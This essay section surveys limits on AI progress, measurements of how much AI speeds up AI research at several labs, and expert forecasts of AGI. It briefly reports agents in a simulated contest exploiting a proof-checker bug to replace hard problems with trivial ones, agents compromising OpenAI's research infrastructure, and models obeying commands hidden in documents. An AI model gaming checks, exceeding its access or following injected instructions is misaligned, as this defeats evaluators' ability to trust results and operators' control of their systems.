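Developers may run out of new high-quality text this decade. They can make up some of the shortage with simulations, practice problems and the best outputs of earlier models. The billions of conversations people have with AI could also provide examples of tasks slightly beyond what a model can already do. These substitutes work best where there is a reliable way to tell good outputs from bad ones, so the shortage may matter more for business strategy than for mathematics.

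Growth may also become too expensive, or require more energy and chips than the world can supply. Even with enough chips, moving data between processors takes up more and more of large models' running time. Revenue from AI could pay for some of this growth, and more efficient algorithms could reduce the need for it.

Large pretrained networks may be the wrong kind of system for AGI. They learn how people act mostly from records of what people did, which don't always contain enough information to determine what an action causes. Models also still invent facts and follow commands hidden in documents. These faults have become less severe with each generation, so developers may be able to fix them by adding components. If not, AI that falls short of AGI could still help researchers find a different kind of system that could reach it.

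Research usually gets harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. But they concede that the tenfold figure includes growth in investment. At constant cost, the same increase would take nearly two years. That is still far quicker than training people, but the extra researchers' experiments would also need computing power.

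The lack of a reliable measure of general ability beyond the human level could also stall progress. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents exposed the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the cheating. AI could help to write tests and monitor for cheating, but that alone would not solve the evaluation problem.

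Finally, governments or companies could deliberately slow AI down, perhaps after an accident, though competition between companies and countries makes this difficult. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an example. After finding in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. Limiting work on one model may therefore do little to slow a company down unless the limit also covers the computing power it frees.

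### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies now try to measure recursive self-improvement, which used to be theoretical. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

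In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. OpenAI counted only how long the agents ran, so an eight-hour failed attempt adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless describes the figure as more than three days of research output. The success rates in the November update are more informative, and they vary greatly by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

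People also still provide much of the direction. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement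 a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer models, or using the term more loosely.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

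The public part of the argument relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

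METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help competitors. Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, since METR's staff saw the private data and took no payment from Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

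The three companies' results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because automating a task speeds up the whole process only in proportion to that task's share of the work. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If writing code takes 30 percent of researchers' time, even instant code would make research only 1.4 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work tenfold, research becomes 5.3 times as fast. Google DeepMind could therefore automate most of its coding without noticeably changing the pace of progress, and OpenAI's agents could double their success rate on some tasks without doubling the pace of research. Output is similarly limited, according to a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa. If coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount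 of other work, faster coding cannot double the amount of code they produce.

The same formula shows why progress could speed up suddenly. Increasing the share of work that is fully automated from 50 to 60 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 2 times to 2.5 times, while increasing it from 90 to 95 percent raises the maximum from 10 times to 20 times. Automating the last tasks therefore adds the most speed, but those tasks may also be the hardest to automate. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate and the computing power for experiments to become the main bottlenecks.

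Some observers expect AI to automate the remaining tasks quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR's assessment found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

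These dates depend on whether AI becomes good at judgment as well as execution. Choosing a research direction is the kind of work where METR has found models weakest. The trend in the total share of work that is automated does not show whether the last part will be as easy to automate. But AI research suits current models unusually well, because it is mostly mathematics and software, and researchers can often test an idea within days.

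This route could lead to superintelligence even if LLMs never become superintelligent. Suppose superintelligence needs a learning method that human researchers would take 20 years to find. If AI doubled the pace of research, the search would take ten years, and at five times the pace it would take four, which is within the near term. LLMs could speed up the search without inventing the method themselves, by making people's ideas much easier to build and test. Superintelligence reached this way would not satisfy the narrow reading of the claim, and it would satisfy the broad reading only if the LLMs contributed most of the important ideas. But if LLMs sped up only the coding, and the search depended on a rare insight, it might still take nearly 20 years.

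### What experts expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view was common before the results of 2026, which included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3. The question also did not define a current approach, so someone who expected AGI from LLMs with continual learning could reasonably have answered "unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence that experts doubted scaling alone would be enough, but weak evidence that they expected AGI to take a long time.

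A larger survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was instead when every occupation would become fully automatable, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so expectations were already shifting quickly before the recent advances.

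Forecasting panels try to improve on such surveys by repeatedly asking the same people about events that can later be checked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts which of three scenarios would best match the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. On average, the experts gave this scenario a 23 percent chance and the slowest one a 28 percent chance. The fastest scenario comes close to superintelligence in research, though it doesn't require a system that outperforms large groups of experts at everything.

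The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for a much earlier date. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year. The group defines superintelligence as much better than the best human at every cognitive task, a less demanding definition than Genewein and colleagues use. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding years later, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's assessment of Anthropic counts against that assumption. According to Mowshowitz, progress is now several months ahead of the original scenario.

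Forecasts like these depend partly on the projections. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If METR's trend turns out to be a poor guide to real work, the forecasts that relied on it will be wrong for the same reason, so a second forecast that agrees with the first because it uses the same graph adds little evidence.

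Hassabis's estimate is slightly later. In January 2026, he gave a 50 percent chance that AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, would arrive by the end of the decade. That standard is higher than matching the median human on most tasks but lower than superintelligence. He also thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, so his forecast supports the view that progress will be rapid more than the view that current methods are enough.

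Experts' recent record is a reason not to trust precise dates. Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about nine years later than it came. Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But earlier experts made the opposite mistake. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The recent errors justify giving early dates more weight than most experts did in 2025, particularly for mathematics and software. They are weaker evidence about abilities that can't be tested quickly, where progress has surprised people less often.

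Genewein and colleagues do not give a most likely date, but they write that the possibility of superintelligence within the next decade or two is hard to dismiss. They think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, because several bottlenecks would have to block it at once. With low confidence, they expect AI either to plateau before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. If they are right, the date of superintelligence depends mainly on whether and when AI reaches AGI. Hassabis and most of the surveyed researchers disagree about how much is still missing for AGI.
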